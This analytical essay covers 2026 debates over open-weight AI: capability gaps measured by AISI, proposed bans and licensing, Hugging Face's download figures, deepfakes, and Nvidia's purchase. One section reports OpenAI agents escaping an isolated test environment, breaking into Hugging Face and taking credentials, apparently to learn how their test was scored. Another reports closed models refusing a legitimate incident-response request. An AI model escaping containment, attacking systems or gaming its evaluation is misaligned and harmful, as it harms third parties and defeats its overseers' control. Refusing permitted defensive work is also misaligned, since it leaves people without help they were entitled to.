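AISI's July study measured how long open-weight models take to match the dangerous abilities of closed models. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

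The institute also had models attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Across both kinds of test, AISI put the open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar gap of four to eight months for AI abilities in general, based on other organisations' data.

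The network estimate is weaker because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The open models were also much cheaper to use. A full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

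GLM-5.2's level of hacking ability was already available to anyone who paid to use Claude Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 added marginal risk by offering that ability at a lower price and on the user's own computer, with no company watching for abuse or able to close the account. That marginal risk is larger than the one Kapoor and colleagues weighed in 2024, when neither open nor closed models could carry an attack very far.

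The delay gives defenders time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar help without the safeguards. It most helps large organisations that have access to those models and can install repairs quickly. A small hospital running old software may not use the time at all. Measuring the gap in months also doesn't show how much ability arrives at once. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the delay held, open models would match them between August and November, though AISI cautioned that its results could not predict this.

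A few months would help much less against biological weapons. Amodei argued that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. He presented this as a concern that testing should resolve, but AISI's results cover only hacking.

### The 2026 argument over bans

The Trump administration had encouraged open-weight models in its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025, but a year later it was considering sanctions on some of the companies that made them. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), K3 approached the best American models at a fraction of the cost. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight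 AI models* (2026) reports that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models to make K3.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on Chinese developers. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several of them on its Entity List, which, as SiliconANGLE explained, would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in remarks quoted by Slashdot, that the government could take the narrower step of stopping its own agencies and contractors from using Chinese models, but he thought a complete ban was impossible. The Atlantic Council called measures amounting to a ban "imprudent and short-sighted" and noted that Senator Josh Hawley, who had written to Meta about LLaMA in 2023, had proposed something similar earlier.

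On 24 July a group of technology companies and investors, including Hugging Face, published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later. The signatories conceded that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that dependence on a few suppliers creates single points of failure. Their economic case resembled Delangue's in 2023, with small specialised models for ordinary work and the largest ones kept for the hardest problems. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it gains when more organisations run their own.

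Anthropic did not sign the letter, but Amodei also opposed a ban. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression, which it could do without publishing anything. He also feared that people would use open models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. A ban on American businesses would not stop them, he wrote, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He wanted tighter limits on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

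Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, replied that Anthropic opposed a ban on open models while wanting to ban whatever makes them good. The criticism is fair on distillation, since a crackdown would hinder a technique that helps cheap models catch up with expensive ones. It is less fair on testing, since Amodei favoured exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'* describes a request by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, for incentives for American companies to publish models and tougher limits on Chinese developers' use of American chips.

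### What the law can still reach

Export controls work on a hosted model because its owner can switch it off. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes an extreme case. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. A government order could not have disabled copies of a model that people had already downloaded. Critics of open release can cite this case as a reason for restrictions, but a business that lost its model overnight because of somebody else's dispute with the government can cite it as a reason to use open models.

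A bill by Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran has the same limit. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to slow or shut down dangerous models. A company could do this on its own servers, but it couldn't shut down private copies of weights it had already published. After publication, the government can still press websites to remove a model and forbid contractors to use it, but these measures would affect law-abiding users first.

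Control therefore has to come before publication. Khawam argued that export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints. Chips are the most obvious one, because developers can't copy them like files. A licence to release a model is another. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Ban Superintelligence Act would go further by creating a federal department to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. The department could move the threshold as the technology improved (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). Neither proposal had become law by early December.

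Licensing in the US also faces a constitutional problem. If weights count as speech, requiring permission to publish them resembles censorship, and US courts allow such requirements only with strict safeguards, such as quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considered it unsettled whether weights are speech but recommended building those safeguards into any licensing system.

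Even a sound American licensing rule would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, whose models anyone in America can download. Amodei acknowledged that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and so would need the Chinese government's agreement. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons might be possible, because China has its own reasons to fear them.

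## Chinese open models, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face and Delangue's later case

In 2023 Delangue credited America's lead in AI to open research and warned that the lead was shrinking as companies published less. Stan (2026), in *American models broke into Hugging Face*, reports Delangue's figures from early August 2026, which show Chinese developers ahead on his own platform. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country, and China had passed the United States in both monthly and total downloads.

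### What the download figures measure

Hugging Face adds to a model's download count when a program requests certain files from the model's page, so the count measures requests, not users. A server that fetches the same model every time it restarts can add many downloads, while a company that downloads the model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds one. Each country's share of downloads also depends on how analysts classify adapted models. If Nvidia alters a Chinese model and publishes the new version, that version could reasonably count as Chinese or American.

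These figures exclude closed models because nobody can download them. A business that uses only ChatGPT, for example, adds nothing to America's share. The 41% therefore describes the use of open models on one website, though the most important one of its kind, and does not show that China leads in AI as a whole.

Delangue attributed the Chinese lead to developers there building openly on one another's results, while the big American laboratories are "building in silos". He said he wouldn't be surprised if Chinese developers began to lead in the most capable models by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Stan called Delangue's explanation convenient for a company that makes its money by hosting open models.

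The explanation is plausible, since a laboratory that can study a rival's methods and weights needs to repeat fewer experiments. But price may explain the downloads just as well. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that companies are looking for cheaper ways to use AI and that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai offer strong programming performance at lower cost. Users who choose a model for its price may not care how its developers share research. American companies also lower their country's share by keeping their best models off the site. If Amodei is right about distillation, Chinese developers have been learning from closed American models as well as from one another.

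Download counts cannot separate these causes. A better test of Delangue's theory would be to check whether laboratories that share their methods improve faster than equally well-funded ones that don't.

### Whether openness has spread power

Delangue's other economic claim was that openness would keep a few large firms from controlling AI. Hugging Face hosted about 200,000 open models at the time of the hearing. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counts more than 3 million, along with 18 million users and over 200,000 companies that use the site. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, and he published these figures when announcing that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face. The figures fit Delangue's picture of many people adapting AI to their own needs.

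Far fewer organisations can train a strong model from scratch. The open-weight models that rival the best closed ones come from a few well-funded developers, including Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Users of these models have gained some independence, because they can keep using a model after its developer stops supporting it, or switch to another. But if those developers stopped releasing open models, most users could not train a successor.

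Some of the power has also moved to Nvidia. Huang wrote that his company contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, with over 500 models and 250 datasets. He explained why in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026), saying that cloud companies bring in only half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drive the other half. Fortune (2026) noted that a strong supply of open models gives customers alternatives to the closed laboratories while keeping more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware.

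### The attack of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into some of the computers that run its service. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running programs and reacting to the results. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the digital keys used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models, datasets or applications, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

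OpenAI later disclosed that the agents were its own. Two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration ...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview on 2 August, Delangue said the attack involved 17,000 actions over four and a half days. He blamed mistakes by OpenAI's engineers and compared the agents to a dishwasher, which nobody checks at every step but which floods the kitchen if it leaks.

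Delangue concluded that withholding models does not work, because an unreleased model had attacked his company. The attack shows that withholding a model does not protect people from its developer's mistakes. It also exposes a gap in Matheny's proposal to test models before release, since these agents escaped during a test. But publishing the weights would not have contained the agents, and it would have let other people run copies of the models that OpenAI could not shut down. Those who want to restrict release mainly fear misuse by outsiders, and an accident inside OpenAI is poor evidence of how likely or harmful such misuse would be.

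### The investigation with GLM-5.2

Hugging Face's account of its defence helps Delangue's case more. Its security team first tried to analyse the records of the attack with closed American models. The company did not name the models, according to Fortune (2026), but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The records contained working attack code, and the models' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that such models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker."

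The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that AISI had tested for hacking ability, on Hugging Face's own hardware and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events. The records, which included stolen credentials, never left the company's systems. Delangue told CBS News that the team had used a version of GLM-5.2 modified by Nvidia, which he called "the American version of a Chinese model". He offered this as proof that a country can use open models wherever they come from.

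Vetted access to closed models might have prevented the refusals. A developer can check in advance that a security team is genuine and relax the guardrails for its members. That would be little help to a team that applies during an attack, and the developer could still refuse. Vetted access also would not keep the records in-house. If Hugging Face had sent them to OpenAI's service, it would have given stolen credentials and evidence to the company whose agents had broken in, before it knew whose agents they were.

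The episode supports the claim that defenders need at least one capable model under their own control, but not that developers should publish their most powerful models. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the records, even though it was months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests. Someone who wants most models open and only the most dangerous held back, as Seger and colleagues did in 2023, could also cite this case.

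The account of the refusals also comes from Hugging Face, which profits when businesses choose open models, and one investigation cannot show how often guardrails hinder defenders. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as defenders can, and a model that examines attack code for a defender may also write it for an attacker.

### The argument from asymmetry

On 23 September 2026 Delangue took his case to the UN Security Council by video, as the last of four briefers at a meeting that France convened. "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). He meant both that attackers may have stronger AI than defenders and that a handful of companies and countries have far more of it than anybody else. He said open tools were less restricted, better for privacy and far cheaper.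 He also warned that human-like descriptions of AI and images from science fiction stir up fear, which leads to poor decisions.

Delangue had explained the security part of this argument to CNBC three weeks earlier. He said that if everyone has the same tools, defences become more sophisticated as attacks do, and the system keeps working. In the same interview, Huang instead wanted defenders to have an advantage, and he expected open models to create one because far more people protect computers than attack them.

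Huang's version depends on those many defenders having the time and skill to use the models, which small organisations often lack. Delangue's version assumes that attackers and defenders with equal tools will get roughly equal results, but an attacker may need only one weakness, while a defender has to find and repair them all. The assumption is even weaker for biological weapons because defences against them are slow, which worried Amodei.

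Publishing weights narrows the gaps between companies and between countries, because a government or business without its own laboratory gets a capable model free. Whether that also makes the world safer depends on which abilities the model has and who else obtains it.

### From documentation to agent records

Delangue also asked the Security Council for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosure, including mandatory sharing of full agent traces. He had told CBS News that these traces record what the engineers asked the agents to do and each step the agents took. Investigators could use them to tell whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI itself had gone wrong. He told the Council that Hugging Face was the first company to publicly disclose an attack by autonomous agents, though similar incidents had happened inside leading laboratories months before. OpenAI has since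 confirmed that its agents played a part in an earlier incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software.

This proposal is stronger than the documentation and rules for particular uses of AI that he asked for in 2023. Rules for particular uses would not have covered OpenAI's agents, which were still in testing and had no customers. A duty to disclose attacks and hand over the traces would cover them, and would apply to a closed developer without forcing it to publish weights.

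The duty to share traces would be hard to apply to open models. OpenAI keeps traces of its agents' activity and has a reputation to protect, but a criminal running a downloaded model will not send them to anyone. The traces may also contain passwords, private data and instructions for repeating the attack. Delangue wanted everyone to be able to learn from them, but a sensible rule would probably require that investigators get the full traces first and that an edited version be published.

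He was more cautious about changing the law on hacking. He told CBS News in August that cyberattacks by agents "need to stay illegal" and that the companies behind the agents should be accountable, which suggests that he saw existing law as a sound starting point. He also asked policymakers to think about how the law should treat this new risk. They may have to, because liability under American anti-hacking law depends largely on whether someone meant to break in, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant the agents to attack Hugging Face.

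When the interviewer asked whether he supported the "kill switch" bill, Delangue did not answer directly but repeated that preventing releases was no solution. The bill concerns orders to slow or shut down dangerous models, which can apply even to an unreleased model on its developer's servers. His objection to release controls therefore does not address much of what the bill would do.

### Sexual deepfakes on Hugging Face

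While Delangue was calling for more transparency from OpenAI, Hugging Face faced questions about its own safeguards. On 30 July 2026 Senator Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee wrote to him about the sexual deepfakes that people were making with Spaces, the applications on the company's website.

Besides testing existing Spaces, AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces to see what people would ask for. It did not advertise them as sexual, but 73% of the requests were sexual. More than 80% of those, and so well over half of all requests, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 95% of the people targeted were women. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests, or about one in twenty of all requests, involved a minor.

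These numbers come from a few Spaces that researchers ran, so they do not give the rate for the whole platform. They also measure requests, not the images people obtained. Still, any operator who looked at the incoming requests would have noticed the problem quickly. AI Forensics concluded that Hugging Face had "virtually no safeguards" against such images.

Hugging Face reportedly said it was working on the problem. Its reply that it could not filter the whole platform makes some sense, because outside developers write the Spaces in many different ways and one filter might not fit them all. But staff could have dealt with the worst cases without a universal filter, by trying AI Forensics' six-word prompt on the most popular image editors and taking down those that followed it.

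Hassan asked what review a Space went through before it became public, how many Spaces the company had identified as capable of making such images, how many it had removed, and how a victim could report one. She set a deadline of 20 August.

Moderation, one of the safeguards Delangue praised in 2023, failed badly in these tests. The failure is a reason not to rely on a platform's published rules without checking whether anyone enforces them. A closed image service can be just as careless, so the failure does not count against open weights in general.

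### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's shareholders would receive about $11.9 billion, and employees who move to Nvidia would receive up to $1 billion in shares. Estrada (2026) put Hugging Face's annual revenue at roughly $150 million, which makes the price about 86 times revenue. That price makes sense only if Nvidia values the platform's position more than its present business.

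Delangue said he had approached Huang over the summer because open-source AI needed "more resources, more scale, more visibility". According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026), Salesforce had also reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face, whose investors included Nvidia's competitors AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Those competitors will profit from the sale, but a platform their customers rely on will now belong to the dominant chipmaker.

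Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open, let people keep uploading and downloading the models they choose, and keep supporting other companies' chips. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) traces these three promises to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. A fourth promise, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware to build or deploy through Hugging Face, comes from Huang's own statements. Huang resigned in November amid reports about his private life and held no post at Nvidia until the board reinstated him 11 days later.

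The deal was still awaiting regulatory approval in early December, and Nvidia expected to complete it in the first half of 2027. In October the Justice Department was asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to a Reuters report cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Delangue defended Huang on television on 6 December and said the next day that his company was "super excited to join Nvidia" (*Hugging Face CEO Says Super Excited to Join Nvidia, Defends Jensen Huang*, International Business Times, 2026).

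The sale fits poorly with what he told Congress about power in the hands of a few firms. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company and already sells most of the hardware that open models run on. It has also been expanding into the models themselves through deals. Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion* mentions a $6 billion agreement in August with Poolside, which builds open-weight models, and Stan reports talks about investing more in Reflection AI, another open-weight developer, or acquiring it.

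Open weights limit what Nvidia could do with the platform, because it cannot recall models that people have already downloaded, and developers can publish new ones elsewhere. The irreversibility that worries Matheny protects users here. But Nvidia could gain an advantage without closing anything, by offering cheaper computing to developers who use its chips or making sure that instructions and software for those chips come out first. Huxiu's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026) reports that The Register wanted regulators to block the deal and compared it to a carmaker buying the main distributor of fuel.

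The purchase also gives Nvidia another reason to oppose restrictions on open models. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* notes that Nvidia's filing lists government limits on open-source AI and on Chinese models among the risks to the business. Delangue had signed the deal three weeks before he addressed the Security Council, so by then he had a large sale to protect as well as a company. He told CNBC that Hugging Face would remain an independent, neutral platform, but Nvidia will be able to overrule him once the sale closes. If the Justice Department made its approval conditional on Nvidia's promises, a court could enforce them.
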